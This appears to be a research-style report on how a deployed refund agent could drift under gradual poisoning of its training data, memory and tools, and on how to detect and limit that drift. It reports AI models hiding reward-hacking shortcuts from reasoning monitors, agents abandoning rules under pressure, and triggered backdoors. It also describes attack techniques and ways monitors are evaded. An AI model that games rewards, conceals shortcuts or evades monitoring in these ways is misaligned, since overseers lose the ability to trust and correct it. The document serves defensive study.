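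Developers now often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) observes that attacks on reward models do not apply here, because there is no learned reward model to poison. However, an attacker can still poison the training problems. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, left the checking program unchanged and added 200 poisoned problems, about 2% of the training set, designed to reward the model only if it also complied with a harmful request. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 67.1% of requests that contained the backdoor trigger, compared with 15.6% for the same model trained on clean problems. Without the trigger, the two models were about equally safe.

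The refund agent has no program that can check whether a refund was deserved, so its rewards would have to come from complaints, ratings or costs. Customers directly influence complaints and ratings.

### Which experiments show slow drift

The closest experimental evidence comes from models that learn during a conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied a chat service that updates a small set of added weights after each user message and discards them when the session ends. In each session, an attacker sent 11 increasingly harmful messages, then made the harmful request itself in a twelfth. A control session received the same messages with the weights frozen, so the difference between the two sessions measures the effect of the updates.

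| Model | Success with frozen weights | Success with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% |

The average rise was 13 percentage points. To explain it, Feng and colleagues approximate the change in the log-probability of a harmful answer as a sum over the 11 updates. Each term measures how far that update moved the weights in the direction that favours the answer, so many small steps in that direction add up. Most of the rise disappeared when the model still answered the attacker's messages but was trained on unrelated text or on harmless text about the same topic, so the content of the training text caused most of the rise.

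In this experiment, an adversary changed a policy through repeated updates with no trigger. But the experiment lasted only one session, and in three of the four models most of the attacker's success came from the conversation itself. A filter on incoming messages also flagged every sequence before the final request. The messages were openly harmful by the end, whereas a fraudster's conversation about a jacket would look ordinary.

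*Layer of Truth* (2025) examined models at several points during continued training on poisoned text. Some models first gave fluent but false justifications for a planted claim. In more severe cases, they repeated themselves while still asserting it. One 7-billion-parameter model repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. The models started asserting false claims before they lost fluency, so an agent that still writes well may already have learned something false.

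| Study | What the attacker influenced | Trigger | How the poison arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Training documents and fine-tuning examples | Yes | During one training run |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples and preferences | Yes | In two stages |
| Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | Optional | In one dataset |
| Hillel and colleagues | Ratings | No | In one dataset |
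| Guo and colleagues | Reinforcement learning problems | Yes | In one dataset |
| Feng and colleagues | Messages in a chat | No | Over 11 updates in one session |
| *Layer of Truth* | Text for continued training | No | Throughout continued training |

A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when its trigger is present, whereas gradual drift appears in ordinary use as a small change from one version to the next. Successful backdoor attacks therefore show that training data can change a model, but they provide little evidence of how far an attacker could shift untriggered behaviour while honest feedback counteracts the change.

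None of these experiments followed a deployed agent through many releases while an adversary added a little poison to each, and there is little direct evidence for such slow adversarial drift. In the studies Baek and colleagues examined, persistent and long-term threats received less coverage than attacks on prompts, memory and tools. Part of this gap reflects their method, because they excluded poisoning studies that had no agent-specific element. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defensive work addresses injection, with less on poisoning.

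This route is becoming more common. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training on ordinary conversations without ratings. Its method shifts the model from its original reply towards the one it would have given if it had already seen the user's next message. If the refund agent learned this way, a fraudster could influence it just by expressing disappointment at each refusal.

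### Planted experiences in memory

An agent's policy can also drift while its weights stay the same. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, writes the memory after session *t* as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ),

where τₜ is everything that happened in the session and U is the procedure that updates the memory. The structure resembles repeated retraining, because each version depends on the one before, so the effects of poison can accumulate.

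*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack on agents that save records of successful tasks and imitate them later. Srivastava and He tested it on a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary documentation but leads the agent to store false records of past successes. These records recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation check, and describe them as safe. The attack needs no trigger, because the agent retrieves the false records whenever a new task is similar enough to the ones they describe.

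The test memory held 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. For 12 routine requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them poisoned. The poisoned records made up 9% of the memory but 48% of what the agent retrieved. The agent combined the results of two searches, one matching words and the other matching meaning, so a poisoned record had to rank highly in only one search to be retrieved.

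Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but their figures measure only what the agent retrieved. The test was small, and they wrote the requests themselves. The attack also requires an agent that runs code it finds in documents. The refund agent does not run such code, but a customer can get a false note into its memory by lying in a conversation.

Other work suggests that retrieving a false memory often leads to a wrong answer. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) gave models either a correct memory or a distorted one and kept everything else the same. The distorted memory raised the failure rate by 93.0 percentage points for Gemma, 83.8 for Qwen and 92.2 for Llama. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent recognised that the right answer to a problem was 61, but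 still doubled it and answered 122. No attacker caused these errors, but a planted memory would reach the model in the same way.

### Beliefs that grow stronger with use

A false memory can multiply through a belief loop like the one ATFAA describes. MetaGPT's agent is vulnerable to this because it adds each task it judges successful to the store it searches next time. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between error propagation, in which a stored error affects later behaviour, and error reproduction, in which the affected behaviour produces a new stored lesson containing the error. After reproduction, deleting the original record leaves the error in the newer lesson.

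Many agents periodically summarise their notes to save space, and this rewriting can strengthen a belief even if the belief is never used. *Memory Is a Derivation* tracked memories through repeated summaries and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or complete. In the refund agent's memory, "customer says a manager may agree to a refund" could become "manager agreed to a refund". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar example of repeated summaries turning a user's mild preference into a strong one.

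Rewriting does not reliably correct mistakes either. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for the way a false claim already in the memory survives each rewrite. An adversary could exploit this by planting a weak, harmless-looking claim and waiting for the summaries to strengthen it. The studies of rewriting did not test this attack, but it is a plausible extension of accidental drift.

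Some attacks on memory don't cause drift. *DriftGuard* (2026) reviews attacks that plant dormant memories, which take effect only in a later session or when a sensitive topic comes up. These attacks resemble backdoors. It also describes MemCollusion, which spreads an attack over several fragments that look innocent individually but cause harm together. Checking each new note separately could miss this, just as checking each stage of training separately could miss the attack that Sanderson and colleagues tested.

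### Sustained pressure during a task

An agent can also depart from its instructions within one long task, without new weights or stored memories. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 programming tasks and a written rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments for breaking the rule, ranging from a colleague's suggestion to a warning about legal penalties. They tested three models on three pairs of values, with ten runs for each condition and the tasks in random order.

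GPT-5 mini showed the clearest drift. Its rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, while the comments argued for checking again. By the ninth task, it broke the rule in every run. When a second model checked only for deliberate violations, the rate started at 0% and followed the same trend. When the rule favoured privacy or security and the comments argued against it, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly followed the rule, but Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up privacy under pressure.

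Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more readily towards values they already hold strongly. An adversary could exploit this by inventing a security concern to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction. The study covered only values related to safety, in small codebases with rules that forced a choice between two options, so the shop cannot infer from it whether a refund agent would give way to repeated appeals for sympathy. Some violations increased without any pressure, which the team attributes partly to the models failing to follow the rule correctly.

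*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested drifted from its original goal under adversarial pressure, and that agents drifted more after spending longer on an intermediate goal. The amount of drift varied widely between models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents the history of a task in which another model had already drifted, and some continued in the same direction. Replacing the model partway through a task may therefore not restore the original behaviour if the new model reads the old history.

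Pressure within a single conversation is not behavioural spoofing, and neither is a prompt injection confined to one conversation, because the agent already had the weakness when the shop approved it. But the effect can last if the shop trains the agent on enough conversations in which customers kept pressing it until it granted a refund. The agent may then learn to grant similar refunds without any pressure.

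## Detecting and limiting gradual drift

Before each weekly release, the shop can test whether the refund agent has become more generous than it should be. The choice of baseline mostly determines whether this test catches fraudsters who change the agent a little at a time. They can evade a comparison with last week's version by keeping each change small, but a comparison with the reference policy measures the total change. Neither comparison finds a backdoor that has not been triggered, so the shop also has to limit what customers can teach the agent and what the agent can do.

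### Comparing each version with the last one

Suppose the shop tests every version on 1,000 newly chosen cases where company rules forbid a refund. The approved version grants a refund in 2% of them. Fraudsters then raise that rate by half a percentage point per update, so it reaches 12% after 20 updates.

A test on 1,000 cases only estimates the true rate. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance. For the difference between two versions with true rates *p* and *q*, it is

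√(p(1 − p)/1,000 + q(1 − q)/1,000).

For the first step, from 2% to 2.5%, the rise of 0.5 points is smaller than the standard error of 0.66 points. An agent that had not changed would show a rise at least this large more than a fifth of the time. For the whole change, from 2% to 12%, the standard error is 1.12 points, so the rise of 10 points is about nine standard errors and chance cannot explain it.

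| Update | Wrong refunds | Rise since the last version, in standard errors | Rise since the reference policy, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.3 | 8.9 |

Waiting makes the first comparison worse, because the estimates become noisier as the rate rises. Larger tests help, but the fraudsters can offset them by taking smaller steps. The shop would need about 7,000 cases per version to bring the first step up to two standard errors, and nearly 27,000 if the fraudsters halved the step. Reusing the same cases each week would remove some of the noise, but the cases could leak into the training data, and the shop would learn nothing about disputes they don't include.

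The weakness is general. Let ε be the largest change that the shop accepts between one version and the next. The distance between two policies can't exceed the sum of the distances along the way, so after T updates

d(π_T, π₀) ≤ d(π₁, π₀) + d(π₂, π₁) + … + d(π_T, π_{T−1}) ≤ Tε.

A rule that accepts changes of up to 1 point a week permits a total change of 52 points in a year, and an attacker who always pushes in the same direction can reach that total. Legitimate changes in random directions would mostly cancel out, which is one reason a team might use such a rule for years without noticing the problem.

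### The cumulative sum test

If the shop compared every version with the reference policy and flagged any rise of more than two standard errors, an unchanged agent would exceed that limit by chance in about 2.3% of tests. Over 52 weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.977⁵² = 70%. A stricter limit would cause fewer false alarms, but the shop would miss a small rise that persisted for months.

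Factories have dealt with the same problem since the 1950s by using the cumulative sum test, which adds up small excesses over time. After update *t*, the running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k).

Here x_t is the measured percentage of wrong refunds, μ₀ is the reference rate, and *k* is an allowance for changes too small to matter. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good results can't build up credit that hides a later rise. With μ₀ = 2, k = 1 and an alarm when the total exceeds 5 points, the drift produces these values:

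| Update | Wrong refunds, x_t | Added to the total, x_t − 3 | Total, S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

If the tests measure the true rates exactly, the alarm sounds at the seventh update. With random variation in the tests, it would sound at the sixth or earlier about half the time. The alarm would also sound if the rate rose to 4% and stayed there, because each update would add 1 point and the total would pass 5 at the sixth.

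Lower values of k and the limit detect drift sooner but cause more false alarms. With k = 1 and a limit of 5, a stable agent would practically never set off the alarm. With k = 0.25 and a limit of 2, the alarm would sound at the third update, but there would also be a false alarm roughly once in several hundred updates. That seems a good trade-off for a weekly release. The tighter settings need an accurate reference rate, however. If the approved version's true rate were 2.5% and the shop had measured it as 2%, every later version would add 0.25 points and the alarm would sound at the ninth update without any attack. The shop should therefore test the approved version on far more than 1,000 cases.

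An attacker who knows the test's settings can raise the rate of wrong refunds to 3% and stop there. The running total would then rise and fall by chance, and the first version of the test would take about 110 updates on average, or roughly two years, to sound the alarm. Until it does, the test limits the attacker's gain: the measured excess over the reference rate, summed over any *n* consecutive updates, is at most *nk* + 5 points. Over 20 updates that is 25 points, compared with 105 for the unchecked drift.

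### Telling an attack from a legitimate update

An alarm suggests that the agent has changed, but the shop still has to find the cause. The cause may be innocent, such as honest customers rating refunds highly. If the shop measured the agent on live refunds instead of test cases, a change in the mix of disputes could also set off the alarm, even if the agent had not changed.

After an authorised rule change, the shop should update only the expected answers that the change affects. For example, if the manager decides that customers may keep items worth under $20, some refunds in the test cases that used to be wrong are now right, and only those cases need new answers. If the shop instead measured a new reference rate for everything, any drift so far would become part of the new reference. An attacker who could guess when the rules were about to change might time the attack to benefit from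 this.

The shop should also run a separate total for each group of disputes that has its own tolerance. More totals mean more false alarms, so each total needs a somewhat higher limit.

### Checking tools by their answers

The refund agent also depends on tools that other companies can change, and altered answers from a tool can change the agent's decisions without any retraining. ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the idea of a fixed reference to tools by storing a tool's answers to up to 512 test inputs, called probes. For each later check, ProbeID resends a random selection of the probes, removes details that ought to vary from the answers, such as timestamps, and rejects the tool if the new answers differ too much from the stored ones.

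Chen and colleagues tested this on tools they had secretly replaced with altered versions. For eight tools whose changes the probes could reach, they compared two ways of measuring a difference. The first counted any mismatch as a full difference. It accepted 15.4% of the replacements with 8 probes, 0.6% with 32, and none with 64 or more. The second gave partial scores for answers that were nearly the same, and it rejected every replacement only with all 512 probes. Neither method rejected an unaltered tool.

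The results were weaker when an agent used the tools for real work. Altered tools returned at least one wrong value in 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it, while the number of corrupted calls fell from 93 to 20. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose changes no probe reached. One of these tools worked on data that a user had to create first, and the probes queried data that did not exist. The agent completed every task in both conditions, so checking task completion alone would not have revealed the errors.

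Probes also have to be secret. If an altered tool gives the right answer on a share ρ of inputs, the chance that at least one of *m* random probes reaches the change is

1 − ρᵐ.

For a tool that is right 95% of the time, 64 probes would have a 96% chance of including at least one input affected by the change. An attacker who knew which probes to expect could answer those correctly and pass every time. Detection can still fail when the probes include affected inputs. In a further test, the partial-score method missed changes to one input in twenty on 14 of 22 tools, even with the full set of probes, because its threshold was set too conservatively to flag such a small difference.

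A full check requires up to 512 calls for each tool, which can take minutes if the tool is slow. Every legitimate update that changes the answers also requires a new reference. The fixed reference is useful when a tool changes gradually. Chen and colleagues followed a tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation, and its distance from the stored answers rose from 0.10 to the maximum of 1.00 within 55 days while its version number stayed the same. They found no sign that the change was malicious.

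The shop could check the courier's tracking tool this way by asking about parcels delivered long ago, whose records should not change. The method works less well for the refund agent, because two runs of an unchanged agent can give different results, so the shop has to compare rates over many cases.

### Baselines that move with the agent

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge drift in outside tools. By default, the system treats the first five calls to a tool server as a baseline. After every three further calls, the model compares recent behaviour with that baseline and scores the drift from 1 to 5, and the system rejects the server if the score is high. The instructions tell the model that change alone is not malicious, and that it should give a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects, such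 as reading sensitive files.

This helps with legitimate updates, and the baseline does not change. But the experiment on drift used a server that switched abruptly to malicious tools between the fifth and fifteenth call. The full system, which also probes servers beforehand and isolates them as they run, stopped an average of 79% to 98% of these attacks, depending on the model. The drift score accounted for 1 to 27 percentage points of that. The full system also wrongly flagged harmless servers, with average rates ranging from 2% with GPT-4o mini to 29% with Qwen3-235B. Zhou and colleagues describe these rates as low, which is hard to accept for 29%.

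Such short windows would not work for the refund agent. Even after the drift had reached 12%, three decisions on forbidden refunds would all be correct 68% of the time, so there would be no error for the model to flag.

Huang and colleagues propose a behavioural fingerprint, a list of numbers that describes how an agent makes decisions, communicates, uses resources and times its work. If the distance between the current fingerprint and the baseline exceeds a threshold, the agent has to pass further identity checks. They want the fingerprints "continuously updated", which would avoid false alarms when an agent legitimately adapts. But updating could also let gradual drift go undetected, as can happen when each version is compared only with the last.

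Suppose the shop moves its baseline one fifth of the way towards each new version. If wrong refunds rise by *c* points per update, the gap between the newest version and the baseline levels off at

c / (1/5) = 5c.

For a rise of half a point, that is 2.5 points. An alarm set at 3 points would never sound, however long the drift went on. The shop can avoid this by keeping two baselines, a moving one to catch sudden changes and a fixed one to catch slow ones. The decision part of the fingerprint would also matter far more than the rest, because a poisoned refund agent would use about the same resources at the same times.

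### Intent profiles

A reference can come from rules and configuration instead of past behaviour. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Microsoft, November 2026) describes how to build an "intent profile" from a company's security and conduct rules, the agent's role, and its developer's configuration. If these conflict, the company's rules come first and the developer's configuration last. The profile lists the agent's purpose, the tasks it may do, the conditions for using each tool, the data it may use, and what it must refuse. Slow drift in the agent can't shift this reference, because the profile doesn't draw on the agent's behaviour.

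The team tested whether a language model with the profile could tell, from a record of what an agent had done, whether an attack had succeeded. The 10,536 records came from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which a program checks the outcome. The main measure was the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen successful attack than to a randomly chosen other run, where 0.5 is guessing:

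| What the monitor used besides the record | Probability of ranking the pair correctly | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.843 | 65.3% |
| The agent's raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% |
| The user's request as the standard (AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor) | 0.909 | 95.9% |
| The intent profile | 0.949 | 75.9% |

The last column uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5. At that cut-off, the profile's monitor caught slightly more attacks than AlignmentCheck (93.3% against 91.2%) but raised many more false alarms. The monitor's figures imply that it flagged about 9% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded. Nearly a quarter of the test runs were successful attacks. If the same error rates held for an agent that wrongly granted 2% of refunds, only about one flag in six would be correct.

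The monitor would be a poor basis for blocking individual refunds, but the shop could still use it to follow a trend. With those error rates, it would flag about 11% of cases when 2% of refunds were wrong and about 19% when 12% were wrong. The shop could feed the share of flagged cases into a cumulative sum test, though this use is untested. The attacks were all prompt injections against four agents running on GPT-4o, so the results provide no direct evidence about drift through training.

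### Why dormant backdoors escape

All these checks work only if the changed behaviour affects something the shop measures. Suppose fraudsters plant a backdoor that makes the agent refund any order whose message contains a certain odd phrase. None of the 1,000 test cases contains the phrase, so wrong refunds in the tests stay at 2% and the running total stays near zero. Larger tests don't help, because the chance that a case misses the backdoor is ρ = 1, so the chance of reaching it in m cases, 1 − ρᵐ, is always zero. This is exactly the principle, drawn from Chu's theorem about layers, that a control can't detect an attack that leaves its inputs unchanged.

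This is the usual design for a backdoor. *Agents of Chaos*, a systematic review from November 2026 with the same title as the earlier paper about impersonation on Discord, catalogued 284 attacks on agents. All 19 attacks it classed as backdoors wait for a trigger, partly because of how the review defined the class.

The shop could include unusual phrases in its tests, but it would have to guess the right one. Controls that act when the trigger appears are more dependable. For example, the tool dispatcher can refuse a refund larger than the price paid, whether the request comes from a backdoor, a drifted policy or a mistake.

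### When the measure improves and the behaviour gets worse

A check can also stop working because training has changed what it measures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

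The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, the silent ones roughly quadrupled:

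1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1.

Anyone monitoring the run by reading the model's reasoning would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the penalized run. That run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other runs.

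Nobody attacked Google's model, but an attacker could benefit from the same effect. Suppose the shop noticed the refund agent writing "the customer seems upset, so I will make an exception" and penalised such explanations in the next retraining. The agent might stop writing them but keep making the exceptions. The shop should therefore run its cumulative sum test on refunds, which it can check against orders and courier records, and keep the test cases and the monitor's flags out of training.

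### Limiting what customers can teach the agent

Prevention starts with provenance, a record of where each training example came from. For the refund agent, this would include the account, the order, the rating, the date and the versions of the model trained on the example. The shop would need this record to find the fraudsters' other ratings after identifying one, though the record does not stop an attack.

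Next, the shop can limit how much any one contributor affects training. In the earlier calculation, fraudsters added 17 refunds a week to 500 honest conversations about kept items, and the refund rate for such items rose from 10% to 61% in 25 weeks. A limit for each account would not stop someone with hundreds of accounts. The shop could instead apply the limit to each group of accounts that share a payment card, address or device, and cap the share of examples from new accounts. Suppose these limits let through only 5 of the 17 fraudulent refunds each week.

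The shop can also train partly on a fixed set of examples that its staff have checked. If half the examples about kept items come from this set, in which 10% show refunds, and half from recent conversations, the new refund rate each week is

p(new) = ½ × 10% + ½ × (500p + 17)/517.

The rate now settles at about 13%, because each retraining pulls the agent back towards the checked examples. The two measures compare as follows, on the same simplifying assumptions as before:

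| Training rule | Refund rate for kept items after 25 weeks |
|---|---|
| No limits | 61% |
| Only 5 of the 17 refunds get through | 30% |
| Half the examples come from a fixed, checked set | 13% |
| Both | 11% |

Capping contributors slows the drift, while the fixed examples also stop it from accumulating. But the fixed examples limit legitimate learning just as strongly, so the manager would have to revise them whenever the company rules changed. They also need protection, because an attacker who could edit them would control half of the training.

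A signed training record makes tampering with any of this easier to detect. After each run, the training job lists the hashes of the training set, the starting weights, the code and the new weights, and signs the list with a key that the rest of the system cannot use. The shop can then prove which data produced which version, and an intruder can't swap the training set after someone has approved it. The signature does not show whether the ratings were honest. *Agents of Chaos* notes more generally that provenance does not establish that a signed model or tool behaves well.

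### Rolling back and narrowing permissions

When the alarm sounds at the seventh update, the shop has to decide which version to restore. Wrong refunds are at 5.5% in the new version and 5% in the one before it, so going back one version would undo only half a percentage point of the 3.5-point rise. The approved version is the safest choice because the drift began with the first update. The running total shows only roughly when the drift began, since it was last at zero after the second update.

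The shop must keep the old weights for at least as long as an attack might go unnoticed. It must remove the fraudsters' ratings before it trains again. It also needs to check any notes the agent saved while it was drifting.

Narrow permissions limit the damage until drift is detected. If the shop normally gives about 50 refunds a week for items customers keep, the dispatcher could pass any beyond the 60th to a person. However far the policy drifts, and even if the agent has a backdoor, it could then make at most 10 more of these refunds a week than usual on its own, an extra $600 at $60 each. Fraudsters could use up the allowance early in the week and push honest customers into a slower queue, but that would draw attention.

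### How much of this researchers have tested

*Agents of Chaos* indicates how little evidence supports defences of any kind. It reviews 98 sources published up to July 2026 and identifies 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly tested the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of these cases (42%). The protection was strong in 32 of the tested cases (about 5% of all 660), partial in 107 and limited in 139.

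The reviewers also sorted 452 safeguards by purpose:

| Type of safeguard | Number | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | 247 | Limits on each contributor's ratings |
| Detective | 141 | The cumulative sum test |
| Containment | 48 | The weekly limit on refunds for kept items |
| Corrective | 14 | Restoring the approved weights |
| Recovery | 2 | Revoking keys and notifying those affected |

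Rollback thus belongs to one of the least studied groups of safeguards, even though a company may discover a slow attack only after it has damaged the model's weights. The counts are approximate, since the two people who sorted the safeguards initially agreed on the type in 69% of the cases they could compare, before settling their differences. Safeguards that have not been tested may also work well.

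A company can fill part of this gap for its own system. The shop could copy its training pipeline, add 17 invented conversations a week to the copy, and count the updates before the alarm sounds. It could then restore the approved version in the copy and check whether the drift returns after the next retraining.

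## A worked threat model of gradual drift

A shop that cannot afford every safeguard has to work out which ones protect most against the attack as a whole, and one way is to combine STRIDE with an attack tree. *Cybersecurity Threat Modeling the Genomic Data Sequencing Workflow* (Pulivarti, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods for laboratories that sequence DNA. Much of its procedure also applies to the refund agent.

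### NIST's model of a sequencing laboratory

NIST published the draft as white paper CSWP 35 and later announced that the final version would become one volume of a larger guide (NIST, 2025). The model covers a laboratory that sequences DNA samples and a research partner that sends the samples and analyses the results. It follows the same four questions as the Threat Modeling Manifesto.

The team drew data flow diagrams of the system and picked out six "high-value dataflows", which cross a trust boundary, do something critical or reach a critical system. They then examined these flows in more detail with diagrams showing the order of the messages. For the refund agent, the obvious candidate for a high-value dataflow is the flow from the conversation log through the filter to the training job.

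The team then applied STRIDE to each element, gave every component and threat its own identifier, and selected ten key threats. They found STRIDE well structured but thought it "fails to tell a story" about how an attacker could turn a listed threat into harm, so they added two attack trees. In one, a researcher runs free analysis software in which an attacker has hidden malware. In the other, an attacker gets into a sequencing machine through the manufacturer's remote access, reaches the laboratory's stored data and encrypts it for ransom.

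A table links each control to its owner and to the threats and attack trees it addresses. Such links need checking, because the table lists the sequencing machine's firewall under the malware tree, but the text describes the firewall as protection against the ransom attack.

The ransom tree is the closer parallel to behavioural spoofing. The data store trusts the sequencing machine, so it also trusts an attacker who controls the machine. Pulivarti and colleagues suggest letting each machine reach only its own data, and only for a limited time. Limits in the refund agent's tool dispatcher serve the same purpose.

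The NIST procedure could still miss slow drift because the team built its trees from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks. ATT&CK excludes attacks that only researchers have carried out, and nearly all the evidence for slow poisoning comes from experiments. Nagaraja and Bahsi also observe that CSWP 35 deals mainly with conventional attacks on fairly static infrastructure.

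The draft gives no ratings for likelihood or impact, because these differ between organisations. An outage could be serious for a laboratory tracking a disease and minor for an agricultural researcher. Omitting the ratings is sensible in a published example, but the shop needs its own.

### The tree for gradual drift

Suppose the shop now pays an outside company to label some conversations as good or bad examples for training. This labelling supplier becomes a sixth outside party in the refund agent's diagram, with an arrow into the training set.

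The tree uses the ordered AND that *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) formalised, with the steps running from top to bottom:

- The agent grants refunds it should refuse, while passing its identity and release checks (ordered AND): **behavioural spoofing**
  - Gain influence over the training data (OR)
    - A. Rate conversations from many customer accounts: spoofing
    - B. Bias the labels from the labelling supplier: tampering
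    - C. Change the conversation log or training set directly: tampering
  - In each of 20 updates (ordered AND)
    - D. Get biased examples past the filter: tampering
    - E. Add to the change from earlier updates: tampering
    - F. Pass the release test: spoofing
    - G. Leave no record that leads back to the source: repudiation
  - H. Claim the refunds: elevation of privilege

The root is behavioural spoofing, but every leaf is an ordinary STRIDE threat. The fraudsters commit spoofing when they pose as many independent customers, and tampering when they use biased examples to change what the agent learns. If the shop keeps no record of which ratings trained which version, nobody can show who caused the change, which is a repudiation threat. At F, the shop accepts an altered version as the agent it approved. At H, the agent uses its own refund authority on the fraudsters' behalf.

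The identity check has no leaf because the shop gives each new version the same key, so the check does not hinder the fraudsters. Information disclosure would need a leaf under F if the test cases could leak, since fraudsters who knew the cases could concentrate on disputes that the test does not cover.

### Rating the leaves

MATRA's scoring rule takes the highest likelihood among alternative routes and the lowest among required steps. Van hamme and colleagues did not rate any attack through training data, so all the ratings below are invented for illustration. The attackers in this example are organised fraudsters of moderate skill. Their capability fit is high for every leaf except C, which needs high skill.

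| Leaf | Capability fit | Residual likelihood | Assumed reason | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Many accounts | High | High | The shop counts every rating equally | High |
| B. Labelling supplier | High | Moderate | The supplier checks some of its staff's work | High |
| C. Direct change | Moderate | Low | Few people can write to the stores | Low |
| D. Filter | High | High | The conversations look like those of satisfied customers | High |
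| E. Accumulation | High | High | Each version starts from the previous one | High |
| F. Release test | High | High | The shop compares each version only with the last | High |
| G. No record | High | High | The shop does not record which ratings it trained on | High |
| H. Refund claims | High | High | The dispatcher checks only the price paid | High |

The likelihood of gaining influence is max(high, high, low) = high. Every other step also has a high likelihood, so the likelihood of the whole attack is high, which counts as 3. Suppose the shop rates the impact as moderate, or 2, because the losses would be noticeable and recovery would take work. The risk score is then 3 × 2 = 6.

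### Twenty successes counted as one

The fraudsters have to get past the filter and the release test 20 times, but this doesn't affect the score, because the minimum of 20 high ratings is still high. The score would remain 6 if the attack needed 500 updates.

Probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose each altered version has a 90% chance of passing the release test, and every other step is certain to succeed. This is close to what the shop's test would give if it flagged any rise of more than two standard errors over the last version, since the first altered version would pass about 89% of the time. The minimum rule puts the whole attack at 90%. If the tests are independent and one failure ends the attack, the chance is

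0.9²⁰ = 12%.

The usual method for attack trees with probabilities is to multiply them. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) defines the probability of an attack as the product of its steps' probabilities, then takes the most likely attack. In one of its examples, an attack has two steps with probabilities of 95% and 1%. Multiplying gives 0.95% and taking the minimum gives 1%, so the two rules give nearly the same result when one step is much harder than the other. The results diverge when an attack needs many steps of similar difficulty, as slow drift does.

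The 12% figure assumes that the attacker can try each step only once, which *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) states explicitly. Whether that holds for the refund agent depends on what the shop does after a failed test. If the shop discards the failed version, keeps last week's and retrains as usual, the fraudsters lose one week but keep their earlier progress. They then need 20 successes in any number of tries, which takes an average of 20/0.9, or about 22 weeks.

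| Chance of passing each test | Minimum rule | One failure ends the attack | Failed attempts can be retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 12% | 97% within 25 weeks |
| 50% | 50% | About one in a million | 96% within a year |

If the attacker can retry, even a test that catches half the altered versions only delays the attack. *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015) reaches the same result in a model where the chance of completing a step within time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). This chance approaches 1 as *t* grows, so an attacker with enough time is almost certain to succeed.

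The shop can move from the last column towards the one before it by treating a failed test as a possible attack, which means restoring the approved version and holding back new ratings until someone has examined them. An unchanged agent would fail a two-standard-error test about once a year (0.023 × 52 = 1.2), so investigating every failure would be practical. This change of procedure alters none of the ratings in the tree, so it does not improve the result under the minimum rule.

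Even 12% makes the attack look less harmful than it is, because fraudsters who fail at the tenth update have already collected refunds for nine. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* deals with partial success by calculating expected damage instead of only the chance of reaching the root. If one failure ends the attack, the expected number of successful updates is

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰ = 7.9.

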